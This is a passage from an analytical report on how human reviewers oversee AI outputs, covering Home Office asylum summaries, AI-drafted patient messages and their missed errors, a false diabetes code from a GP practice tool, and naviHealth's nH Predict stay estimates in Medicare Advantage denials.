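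The small share matters more for the people using the summaries. In the pilot, specialists caught bad summaries before anyone relied on them. In live use they check too few to do that, so the decision-maker, who owns the decision, is now also the only reviewer of nearly every summary. Anyone who notices a bad summary can report it to a feedback inbox, which received seven reports in the four months. If the Home Office produced only 5,000 summaries in that time, a 15% failure rate would mean 750 were unfit for use. Some decision-makers may have spotted a fault and used the transcript without reporting it, and others may have noticed nothing, but we can't tell from seven reports how many did each.

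The Home Office also checks decisions every month, partly to see whether the caseworker considered all the evidence. Ministers confirmed that this check does not cover the summaries. Open Rights Group wrote that the summaries had no quality assurance at all, but specialists did examine 203 of them. The monthly check could still catch an omission if the assessor read the transcript as well as the decision and noticed that the decision ignored the banned party.

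### The legal opinion and the ministers' replies

The three barristers measured the tools against the UK AI Playbook, government guidance from February 2025 that sets out ten principles for departments that use AI. The Playbook is not legislation, but the barristers argued that courts could draw on it when they apply existing law. Its fourth principle is "You have meaningful human control at the right stage". (The "meaningful human involvement" test in data protection law is separate.)

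The barristers doubted that the Home Office met this principle. They argued that both tools create new text that filters the facts, so a decision-maker might rely on that text at the expense of the source material. They could find no clear guidance telling decision-makers to consider all the source material, and they were not satisfied that the Home Office had the technical measures or audits to make sure this happened. Alsherif and Deen (2026), an Open Rights Group campaigner and a colleague at SOAS University of London, argued in their briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions* that a signature on the final decision does not solve the problem, because the tools have already shaped what the caseworker read.

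The opinion also identified two missing safeguards: decision-makers could not trace a statement in the summary back to the transcript, and applicants could not correct a summary they never saw. In an academic commentary, Johari (2026) explained that this is more serious than a poor index because ACS reconstructs the applicant's account instead of retrieving it, and does not show where its version differs from the original.

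A small change in a summary could matter a great deal in an asylum claim. Suppose an applicant says that soldiers came "after the rains, perhaps in March", and the summary gives the date as March. A doctor's letter about his injuries is dated April. The letter roughly agrees with the transcript but seems to conflict with the summary, so the decision-maker may doubt his honesty. She could settle the matter by finding his original words in the transcript, but that is harder without a page reference.

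The barristers made three main arguments from existing law:

- Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. A state must examine rigorously a person's claim that they would face such treatment. The barristers thought that a process that risked overlooking material facts, without adequate safeguards, would be unlikely to meet that standard.
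- Under the Tameside duty, which takes its name from a 1970s court case, a public body must make reasonable enquiries before it decides. The barristers argued that the Home Office had a heightened duty to investigate how accurate its tools were, how they affected decisions and whether they discriminated.
- A decision can be unlawful because of the reasoning that led to it, even if the result is one that a reasonable official could have reached. The barristers saw a significant risk of this "process irrationality" where a decision-maker relied on the summaries and did not examine the source material in full.

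These are the arguments of lawyers hired by a campaign group, and the opinion includes no judge's endorsement of them. The barristers also worked from public information, before the full rollout. A month later, Norris stated plainly that decision-makers must read everything, which filled one of the gaps the barristers had found but not the gap in auditing. Alsherif and Deen reported in June that caseworkers did not have to verify the AI output against the source material. Both accounts can be true, because a person can read a whole transcript without comparing it with the summary. If decision-makers read the whole transcript, an omission in the summary matters much less, so the effect of omissions depends largely on how well the Home Office enforces the reading rule.

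Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office, when asked, confirmed it had not followed the Playbook's principles and referred to the pilots. That explains why it did not follow them in 2024, before the Playbook existed, but not why it did not follow them in the ACS rollout, which began 14 months after the Playbook was published.

Ministers have been consistent about what applicants are told. Norris told Parliament in April that the Home Office does not release details of its processes or tools to asylum claimants, and that AI had not changed this. His successor, Anna Turley, wrote in August that applicants "are not specifically told AI has been used in the consideration of their claim". A reasonable argument for this position is that caseworkers have always been able to make private notes on an interview, and nobody expects them to send those notes to the applicant for approval. Sending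 out every summary would also mean translating it, waiting for a reply and dealing with corrections, which could take longer than the 23 minutes saved.

An AI summary is less like private notes than it looks, because it can shape a caseworker's view before she has read anything, while her notes record what she noticed in her own reading. The applicant is also the person most likely to spot an omission, since he knows what he said about the party. The DBS sends people the evidence against them before it bars them. An asylum applicant can appeal a refusal, but if the decision does not mention the party, he cannot tell whether the decision-maker rejected that part of his story or never read it.

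### Inspections, challenges and a change of model

Outsiders have struggled to get the information they need to test the Home Office's claims. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information, ruled on a request for material about the evaluation of the pilots. The decision notice, ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), allowed the department to withhold the material under exemptions for developing government policy and for information received in confidence. The Home Office has released its data protection assessments only in redacted form, and it has not published the prompt that tells the model what to put in a summary.

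Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reported in late October that the regulator, now the Information Commission, is investigating another refusal. This time the Home Office had declined to tell Open Rights Group how staff use the two tools and what training they receive. The ICIBI has also asked the group for information while it chooses its inspection topics for 2027. It would not confirm which topics it was considering, but it recalled an earlier finding that the effectiveness and reliability of one of the tools "were varied". The Home Office ruled out an independent audit for now, saying the tools were still in "early deployment and iteration", but promised to publish updated evaluations.

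Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* announced that the legal opinion opened the way for court challenges by applicants who believe that AI played a part in their assessment, but an applicant who is not told about the tool has little basis for that belief. According to Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*, the Home Office scrapped a tool that gave visa applicants risk scores in 2020 after a legal challenge. In July 2026 a judge accused the department of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused a claim by a Moroccan woman and her child. Bot Mutiny's account does not connect that document to either ACS or APS, so the case is not evidence about the summaries.

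The benefits are also uncertain. The Home Office estimated that the two tools together could save about an hour per case. Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly number of initial decisions after April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time between interview and decision had risen by 29%. Time saved on transcripts has therefore not yet produced faster decisions overall. These figures do not show that the tools slowed decisions, because other things changed too. The number of people waiting for a first decision halved in the year to June 2026, so there may have been fewer cases ready to decide, and staffing may also have changed.

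The model behind the tools may also change soon. OpenAI told WIRED that it would retire GPT-4 in January 2027. WIRED reported that the tools run on GPT-4, but Open Rights Group names the later GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether the retirement affects the tools. If the Home Office switches models, the 9% and 22% figures will not describe the summaries that decision-makers receive. Specialists would have to check a new sample, and they could fail summaries for omitting a material fact, as in the pilot.

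## Draft replies and letter summaries in medical practices

A patient's online message to a doctor is usually one short paragraph, unlike the transcript of an asylum interview. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 69 and 83 words in two samples of real messages from an American hospital. A doctor checking an AI draft against such a message has the most important source material on the same screen and can read it in half a minute. If doctors still overlook serious errors, long files cannot be the only reason reviewers miss them.

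A reply can also decide more than it appears to. A doctor who tells a parent that a stomach bug will pass has in effect closed the case, as a DBS caseworker can at the first stage. The parent may not write again until the child is much worse.

### From the message to the reply

American patients send about twice as many portal messages as they did in 2020, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Patient portal messages doubled since 2020, study finds*. Primary care doctors receive almost 50 a day, as Biro and Ratwani noted in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*. Hospitals have therefore looked for software to draft replies.

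*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Dutch teaching hospital used such drafts in spring 2024. The tool that wrote them was part of an electronic record system from the American company Epic.

1. A patient writes a message in the hospital's portal, an online account for reaching the care team.
2. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo model sorts the message into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork.
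3. The category determines which prompt the software uses. The prompt combines written instructions with the message and facts from the patient's record, such as age, allergies and current medication.
4. GPT-4, a more capable model, writes the draft.
5. The clinician sees the message and the draft together, and clicks to start either from the draft or from a blank reply.

When a clinician starts from the draft, its text appears in the reply box, where they can edit it, delete it or leave it unchanged before sending. The Dutch hospital required clinicians to review every reply. The software stopped them from sending a draft straight from the first screen, but it could not ensure that they read it.

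Other people had already shaped the reply by then. The clinicians could not see the prompts, and an agreement with Epic prevented the hospital from publishing them. The hospital had also instructed the model not to give medical advice, because of European medical device rules. A doctor who found a draft vague might not have known that this instruction was the reason.

### Four faulty drafts

In April 2025, the journal npj Digital Medicine published an experiment by Joshua Biro, Raj Ratwani and colleagues on how often doctors catch errors in such drafts. They recruited 20 practising primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each doctor received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained errors. Biro and Ratwani did not name the AI model in their account of the work.

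| Error in the draft | What a doctor needed in order to catch it |
|---|---|
| A typing error in the name of a medicine | A careful reading of the draft |
| Out-of-date advice on Covid-19 vaccination | Knowledge of the current guidance |
| Too little urgency about a possible blood clot | The patient's message and clinical judgment |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis treated as a stomach bug | The patient's message and clinical judgment |

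Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a patient's message with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone who lacks insulin. The condition needs emergency treatment, but the AI-written draft reply gave generic advice about stomach viruses. Only five of 20 doctors noticed the problem.

The doctors did little better on the other errors. Between 13 and 15 of them failed to deal with each one, according to a summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one caught all four.

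Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four edited the draft but left the error in. A clinic that took any edit as proof of proper review would have counted those doctors as careful.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that, in a survey after the task, 95% of the 20 doctors found the drafts helpful, 90% found them trustworthy, 70% found them accurate, and 80% agreed that they reduced their mental workload. Fifteen doctors considered the drafts safe to use, but at least 14 of those 15 had sent a patient a reply containing an error during the task.

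The ketoacidosis draft left out the most important possibility. A DBS caseworker might have to read to page 58 to find such an omission, but here the child's symptoms were in the message itself. Some doctors may have skimmed the message and relied on the draft, while others may have read about the symptoms and accepted the draft's stomach bug explanation anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguished these as the weak and strong forms of automation bias. The count of missed errors doesn't show which form occurred. The two need different remedies, because requiring doctors to read the message first would help only those who skimmed it.

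Only 20 doctors took part, and 13 missed an error, so the true rate among similar doctors could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. All of them came from one region, and they may have been careless because the messages were simulated and no real patient was at risk. But they also had reasons to be alert, since they knew researchers would examine their replies, and four faulty drafts in 18 may be more than a clinic would tolerate. More importantly, no group answered the same messages without drafts, and some doctors might have mistaken ketoacidosis for a stomach bug on their own. The experiment measured how often errors survive a review, so it can't show how many errors the drafts caused.

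An earlier experiment, published in 2024 by Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, did include unaided replies. Six cancer specialists answered questions from 100 invented patients, then edited GPT-4's answers to the same questions. Their edited replies were closer in length and content to the drafts than to the replies they had written alone. Left unedited, 7.1% of the drafts could have put the patient at risk and 0.6% at risk of death, most often because GPT-4 had not told the patient to seek care urgently. The drafts about the blood clot and the sick child failed in the same way.

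### Why better drafts get less scrutiny

Fourteen of the 18 drafts in the Biro experiment were sound, and the researchers thought that this "may have resulted in vigilance decrement", a decline in attention. Psychologists use the term automation complacency for people's habit of watching a machine less closely the more reliable it is. A doctor who has found nothing wrong in ten drafts has learned that checking rarely finds an error, and with a full inbox she will spend the time on other work. Biro and Ratwani named two other causes. A plausible diagnosis in a draft makes it harder for the reader to think of a less likely one, and people examine a draft less critically when it agrees with what they already expect.

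Improving the model may weaken the human check, because doctors who come to trust it may miss more of its faults. Suppose, using invented figures, that a clinic sends 1,000 AI-drafted replies a week. If 10% of the drafts are faulty and the doctors miss half of the faults, 50 faulty replies go out. If a newer model makes faults in only 2% of drafts but the doctors miss 90% of them, 18 go out. Patients are safer, but the doctors now catch two errors a week instead of 50, and the clinic can still describe them as its safeguard. The models behind the experiments in this section date mostly from 2023 to 2025, and today's models probably write better drafts, so the published miss rates could be too low for current practice.

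An experiment with mammograms supports the idea that people come to trust a tool too much when it is reliable at first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to establish the product's credibility, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

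Clinicians' reports about their own work are consistent with this. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of staff at a large Romanian hospital, conducted between January and March 2026. The 56 people who regularly used AI for clinical documents, mostly ChatGPT in versions the researchers did not record, reported checking an average of 70% of the documents line by line. Thirty-six had found at least one error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, but the association was modest, and a survey taken at one time cannot show whether the trust or the reduced checking came first.

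Other studies found that review worked well. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice tools, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) describes a small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital in early 2025. Seventeen eye doctors wrote discharge summaries and referral letters for simulated patients, eight by editing drafts from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and nine from scratch. Specialists who did not know how each document was produced rated the edited drafts above the unedited ones, and in most respects above those written from scratch.

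These results can be reconciled with the Biro experiment because the two studies measured different things. The Kyoto specialists rated whole documents on qualities such as language, conciseness and accuracy, while Biro's team checked whether particular dangerous errors reached the patient. Edited drafts can be better on average than unaided ones and still contain a mistake that sends a patient home with a clot. The type of error also matters, because reviewers find omissions particularly hard to spot, as *For the record* notes. In a separate simulation, Biro and Ratwani found 127 errors in 44 AI notes of consultations, most commonly omissions. The ten doctors in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a 2026 study of AI summaries of patients' charts, also reported missing information more often than invented facts.

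### What clinicians do with drafts at work

In live systems, clinicians don't use most drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 American studies published from 2023 to 2025. Seven tested drafts in live record systems, all using GPT-4 inside Epic's software. Average use was no higher than 20%. In a pilot with 162 clinicians, published in 2024, staff used a fifth of the drafts and spent as long on their messages as before, but reported less strain and exhaustion. In another study, only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. In a third, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading and sent longer replies.

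The Dutch hospital had more willing users. Its 100 clinicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, although fewer than half of those replies kept more than a tenth of the suggested text. When clinicians kept a good part of the draft, they took 53 seconds to begin their reply, compared with 34 seconds when starting from a blank one, and then took 14 seconds less to finish. Total time was about the same, at 153 seconds against 157. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues in effect measured a shift from writing time to reading time. The extra 19 seconds would be enough to read a typical 54-word reply once, so many of these clinicians probably read the drafts.

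A much larger study followed at NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York, covering more than 55,000 patient messages from October 2023 to August 2024. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that staff started from the draft in 19.4% of cases where they saw one. NYU Tandon does not name the model. Use began at 12% and rose to about 20% as the prompts improved, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*.

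Staff who used a draft took a median of 331 seconds to reply, compared with 355 for those who wrote from scratch. The 24-second difference may partly reflect easier messages, because staff chose which drafts to use. Even if the saving is real, it applies to only one message in five, so it averages less than five seconds across all messages. An unused draft also takes time if someone looks at it. The researchers estimated that reading the draft and the message takes 135% longer than reading the message alone, so an unwanted draft would quickly cancel the average saving.

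People who turn down four drafts in five are not approving everything the machine writes, but this is weak evidence that they catch errors. Staff at NYU preferred drafts that were shorter, easier to read and more informative, with doctors leaning towards neutral wording and support staff towards warmth. A brief, friendly and readable reply about a stomach virus would do well by those standards even if the diagnosis were wrong. The Biro experiment may still overstate the danger in practice, because some doctors who missed an error in a draft they had to review might have chosen a blank reply at work.

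Drafts can also change who owns the decision. TechTarget reports that the NYU researchers observed that drafts let support staff handle more of the messages. This can free doctors for harder cases, and much inbox work doesn't need a doctor. But Biro's participants were all doctors, and most of them missed the ketoacidosis. A receptionist given the same message and draft has less knowledge with which to question the draft, and no doctor will see the message unless she passes it on.

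### What an editing score measures

In 2026, Seegmiller and colleagues at Dartmouth College studied the work of editing AI-drafted replies, using 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinicians from 2020 to 2024. They used about 144,000 of the conversations to train models and built three test sets, totaling 700 cases, from the rest. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes the research as a study of a portal that uses AI to draft replies, but the hospital had not put any of the models into live use, and nobody observed a clinician editing.

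For each test case they had a reply written by a clinician and a draft written by a model. A second AI model, a version of Llama 3 that they had trained for the purpose, compared the two and counted the matching content (M), the content a clinician would have to delete from the draft (D) and the content she would have to add (A). The score for the draft was then:

2M / (2M + D + A)

The researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-OSS on the same 100 partly synthetic cases, scoring drafts from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a prompt that described eight themes of a good reply, had the best score among the large commercial models, 0.26. Qwen3-8B, a small model that a hospital can run on its own computers, scored 0.25 after special training. The researchers concluded that these models would reduce clinicians' edits by 25% to 26%.

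In an example with rounded numbers, a clinician wants to send five sentences, and the draft has ten, two of which match hers. She must delete eight and add three, so the score is 4 / (4 + 8 + 3), or 0.27. If none had matched, she would have had to delete ten and write five, so the matches reduce her changes from 15 to 11, or by 27%. The score therefore compares her with someone who has to clear away a useless draft. A clinician starting from a blank reply would only have to write five sentences. With the draft, she writes three but also has to read ten and decide which eight to delete, so she may save or lose time depending on how quickly she can decide.

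Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the study, guessed that drafts would bring a substantial benefit only if clinicians had to edit less than 30% of each one. In the Gemini result, about 80% of the draft's content had no match in the clinician's reply.

Much of that mismatch is not error. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another in 40 of the cases, the score was 0.24. The best models' drafts were about as close to a clinician's own reply as a colleague's reply was. A clinician who deletes four sentences in five may be correcting mistakes or just writing differently, so an organisation cannot use the amount of editing to measure how well its staff check drafts.

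The themes in the drafts are more relevant to who decides. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies. Without special guidance, the three small models tested did so in 2% of their drafts. They offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts and a treatment plan in 82%, compared with 34% and 19% of clinicians' replies. One message came from a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and felt constantly sick. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

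A doctor who checks that draft for accuracy may find nothing false in it. But the draft contains no question, so the woman's message looks ready for an answer, as the tenant's complaint did once it was labeled "missed appointment". Training the small models on examples built around the eight themes helped somewhat, and 29% of their drafts then included a question about symptoms.

### A diabetes diagnosis that nobody made

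An AI summary can do more lasting damage than a draft reply because other people and systems keep using the record that contains it. In July 2025, Nolan reported in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* that a healthy man in London, in his mid-twenties and without diabetes, had received a letter inviting him to a yearly eye screening for people with diabetes.

His GP practice used Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health, to help staff process incoming documents. Annie suggests a summary and a set of codes (standard labels that software can search), and a member of staff reviews them before filing. The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis around the time the false entry appeared. Nolan does not name the model that Annie uses.

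| Stage | What happened | What went forward |
|---|---|---|
| Annie | Produced a summary with chest pain, probable angina, type 2 diabetes and a list of drugs with doses, and no tonsillitis | A draft for a reviewer |
| Medical summariser at the practice | Spotted the mistake, began a corrected version, was distracted and saved the original | A patient record with a false diagnosis |
| Screening service | Invited the man to an eye check, presumably because of the record | A letter |
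| The man and a nurse | Questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test the next day and looked at his notes | The discovery of the error |

The summary also placed the hospital at "456 Care Road" in "Health City". This looks like placeholder text from a sample letter, though nobody has published an explanation of how it got there. Anyone who read the address would have known that something was wrong. According to the practice, the summariser did notice, but then saved the wrong file, so the sign-off was attached to the version they had rejected. Automation bias does not explain the mistake, because the summariser had not accepted the AI's text.

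After that, no step involved deciding whether the man had diabetes. English screening services receive a monthly extract of data from GP practices that depends on the codes in the records, as the government's guidance *Diabetic eye screening* explains. A screening service invites the people on its list and has no reason to diagnose them again. Its staff, and anyone else who later used the practice's data, would reasonably assume that a clinician had made the diagnosis, although none had.

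The error came to light because the invitation reached somebody who knew it was wrong. The opposite error is harder to notice. The same guidance describes a practice that used incorrect codes for a person who did have diabetes, so the screening service never received the person's details. A summary that left out a real diagnosis could have the same effect, and no letter would alert the patient. An NHS employee told Nolan that patients who are elderly or who read poorly may not question a false entry either.

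Speaking for the practice, Dr Matthew Noble, whom Nolan describes as a representative of the NHS, called the incident "a one-off case of human error". He said that the practice made limited use of supervised AI, and that AI never processes documents by itself, since a person must review each one before anyone acts on it or files it. Anima Health did not respond to Nolan's questions, so the only public explanation came from its customer. That explanation placed the fault with the summariser, who was closest to the failure and had noticed the original mistake. The NHS employee disagreed, saying that such errors are "fairly inevitable" if the AI produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both can be right, since somebody did save the wrong version, but the slip mattered only because the tool had invented a diagnosis and the software allowed a person to file it in one action.

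Annie was registered as a Class I medical device, the category for low-risk products such as examination lights. According to Nolan, a clinician must review the output of tools in that class before it enters the record, but Noble referred only to a "human reviewer". GP practices often employ trained administrators as medical summarisers, and Nolan does not say whether the reviewer was a clinician. This matters for ownership because an administrator can check a summary against a letter but has no authority to diagnose diabetes. Anima was seeking registration in Class 2a, which brings stricter controls on the product but would leave open who in a practice should approve a new diagnosis.

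Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026) includes another patient's complaint about Anima's system for triaging patients' requests. The patient wrote that several times the GP had not seen information the patient had entered, "which led to things being missed". This is one person's account, and the cause may have been the software, a summary or a GP in a hurry.

### Clinical safety officers and hazard logs

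In England, two standards set out who is responsible for the safety of health IT systems. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that puts the system into use, such as a hospital or GP practice. Each organisation must name a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management, and keep a hazard log, which lists the ways the system could harm a patient. For each hazard, the log records possible causes, how likely and severe the harm would be, and the controls that reduce the risk. The organisation then explains in a safety case why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and the clinical safety officer approves the safety case.

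One hazard of a tool like Annie is that the summary contains a diagnosis that is not in the letter. The obvious control, having a person review the summary before filing it, failed at the London practice, so a useful hazard log would also cover the ways a review can fail. It might list separately that the reviewer misses the error, and that the reviewer finds the error but saves the wrong version. A practice can address the second hazard without asking anyone to be more careful. The software could discard the original draft as soon as somebody starts to correct it, or refuse to file a new long-term diagnosis without a separate confirmation. Biro and Ratwani similarly suggested highlighting critical parts of draft replies, such as the names of medicines, so that doctors check them.

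The standards settle some questions of ownership. The manufacturer cannot leave all risk assessment to its customers, and a practice cannot use the manufacturer's paperwork in place of its own. If a hazard keeps recurring, a named clinician on each side must consider whether the controls are good enough. The tenant in the housing example was not protected by rules like these.

A clinical safety officer judges whether a practice can use the tool safely in general and may never see a single summary, so the officer is not the decision owner for any patient. The hazard log can include a statement that staff review every document, but it does not record who reviewed the letter about tonsillitis or how long they spent on it. The officer's approval also depends on an estimate of how often reviewers catch errors. If the log contains the assumption that doctors will notice most dangerous drafts, the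 Biro experiment is a reason to revise it.

Nolan's article does not mention a safety officer or a hazard log at the London practice, so their role is unclear. In June 2025, a month before the incident became public, Anima's *Full Compliance with NHS England AVT Requirements* (2025) declared that the company met every NHS England requirement for voice tools, including those on safety. The declaration covered software that turns speech into notes, not the product that summarised the letter.

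Even a complete set of safety documents would not have made anyone responsible for deciding whether to add type 2 diabetes to the man's record. A practice could assign that decision by requiring a named clinician to confirm every new long-term diagnosis against the original letter before the code takes effect. Most letters contain no new diagnosis, so they would need no extra work. In this case, the clinician would have seen that the letter was about tonsillitis and contained no diagnosis of diabetes.

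## Insurance denials in US health plans: predictions and batch sign-off

US health insurers already work under a rule like the one that might have protected the man in London. Software can sort and prepare cases, but only a clinician can decide that a patient does not need care. Two disputes show how much room the rule leaves. A subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, set staff targets for keeping nursing home stays close to a computer's estimate. At Cigna, another large insurer, doctors reportedly signed denials in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

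### Who can refuse to pay

Insurers pay only for care they consider medically necessary. They can check this before treatment (prior authorisation), during a stay in a hospital or nursing home (continued stay review) or after the bill arrives.

The UnitedHealth dispute concerns Medicare Advantage, which lets people receive their Medicare benefits through a private insurer. Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. The government pays the insurer a largely fixed amount for each member, so the insurer keeps more money when a member's nursing home stay is shorter. A shorter stay can also be better for the patient, since most people want to go home and some nursing homes used to keep patients longer than necessary.

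Medicare covers a nursing home stay if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only as an inpatient. Someone who could have the same therapy at home does not qualify.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes who applies this test at naviHealth, the subsidiary that manages such stays for UnitedHealth's plans and for other insurers. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are licensed nurses, therapists and similar professionals, deal with patients and nursing homes. A coordinator may approve care, but one who cannot establish that the care is necessary must refer the case to a medical director, a physician who reviews the patient's clinical information. Only a medical director may deny care, so on paper every denial has a physician as its decision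 owner. NaviHealth has about 122 medical directors, or one for every 16 coordinators.

### What nH Predict estimates

NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing home. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, watched a coordinator use it for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease. The coordinator entered his diagnoses and answered questions about his daily life, such as how much trouble he had eating with a spoon. Within minutes, the software compared him with similar people in a database of 6 million past patients and estimated a stay of 17 days. Its full report is six pages long and includes a target discharge date.

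The Medicare test depends on what this patient needs now, while the estimate is based on how long similar patients stayed. Some of those patients will have left because they had recovered, but others may have left because a relative could look after them or because their insurer had stopped paying. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that the software was in effect learning the inequalities of the existing system.

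Even an accurate average can be wrong for many patients. Suppose that ten similar patients need 8, 10, 12, 13, 15, 16, 18, 20, 24 and 34 days of care (invented figures). The average is 17. An insurer that stops paying for all of them on day 17 cuts off four people too early, and the patient who needs 34 days is covered for only half of them. When STAT investigated, NaviHealth had published no study of how well its predictions matched patients' recoveries. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* quotes a NaviHealth spokesperson as saying that the predictions "are estimates only".

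### Frances Walter's 16.6 days

In 2019, Frances Walter, an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman who lived alone, entered a nursing home with a shattered left shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. Her Medicare Advantage insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth to manage nursing home care, and naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimated that she could leave after 16.6 days.

According to records that Ross and Herman obtained, naviHealth staff repeatedly referred to the 16.6-day prediction when they assessed whether she still met the coverage requirements. Two days before the insurer denied coverage, a naviHealth medical director cited the prediction in asserting that she had recovered too much to meet Medicare's criteria. On the 17th day, the insurer stopped paying. Medical notes from that June showed that her pain was at the top of the scale and that she could not dress, use the toilet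 or push a walker without help.

Walter appealed, and more than a year later a federal judge called the insurer's conclusion "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars for over three weeks of treatment. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

A human took part in every formal step, and a physician made the finding that the rules reserve for a clinician. The file also records the physician's reason, so it is more informative than a signature alone. But it does not show whether the medical director left the nursing notes unread, read them but trusted the number more, or reached the conclusion on other grounds and added the number as support. Only the first two would be automation bias. The physician did not become a moral crumple zone, since STAT blamed the insurer and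 its software.

UnitedHealth was not Walter's insurer and did not buy naviHealth until May 2020, though her case is often told as a story about UnitedHealth. A case from that summer did involve UnitedHealth's own plan. Dolores Millam had broken her leg, and her doctor had told her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. The software predicted a 15-day stay. A couple of days after the predicted date, notice came that payment had ended, while staff were still moving her with a mechanical lift. She stayed nearly three months, at a cost of almost $40,000, before a judge ordered the insurer to pay.

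### A target of less than 1%

Former employees said that after the purchase, managers began to treat the predicted date as one that staff had to meet. Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained support this account. In 2022, naviHealth set coordinators a target of keeping their patients' stays within 3% of the days nH Predict had estimated. For 2023, it narrowed the target to less than 1%. naviHealth calculated this across all of a coordinator's patients together, so under the 2023 target, ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay for a total of fewer than 101 days.

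That leaves coordinators very little room to disagree with the software. One coordinator had 27 patients on an ordinary day. If the estimate for each was 17 days, the total was 459 days and the allowance was less than five. One patient who needed an extra week would exceed it unless another went home early. If patients' needs varied as much as in the invented group of ten, a coordinator with 27 such patients would miss the target more than four times in ten, even if the estimates were right on average and every patient went home on the right day.

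UnitedHealth told STAT that the target used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. If a coordinator missed it, supervisors looked more closely at the reasons. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a coordinator, described more pressure. NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals that included length of stay, although she had also missed paperwork deadlines. She recalled that when a 78-year-old man reached his predicted date but could not yet climb stairs, a manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down them on his bottom.

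UnitedHealth argued in its court filing that the coordinators' targets were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny care, but the targets affect the decisions coordinators do make. Approving more days is the one coverage decision a coordinator owns, and the target penalises her for making it too often. Each referral to a medical director is also a decision not to approve. The coordinator assembles the medical records and chooses whether to press for more care or recommend a denial, so the physician starts from a file put together by someone with a reason to prefer the predicted date. By Sterz and colleagues' criteria, the coordinator has causal power and epistemic access, but the employer has damaged her fitting intentions.

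Some coordinators disagreed with the estimate, and physicians overruled them. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained that medical reviewers were ending coverage for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor answered that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager at naviHealth told STAT that the company was unaware of the complaints and trained its physicians to read every document in a case.

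NaviHealth also limited what coordinators could approve. Until November 2023, they had to send most prior authorisation requests for permanent nursing home residents straight to a physician. The company said these cases were complicated and needed a doctor's expertise. A current and a former employee said the physicians usually denied these requests. A rule that only a doctor may deny care does not prevent an insurer from also requiring a doctor's approval for some patients.

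### What each side says the software decided

| Question | UnitedHealth's account | The account of former staff and the patients suing |
|---|---|---|
| Who denies care? | Only medical directors, using Medicare's criteria and without relying on nH Predict | Physicians sign, but the estimate dictates the result |
| What is the estimate for? | Planning for discharge and helping to set review dates | A discharge date that staff must meet |
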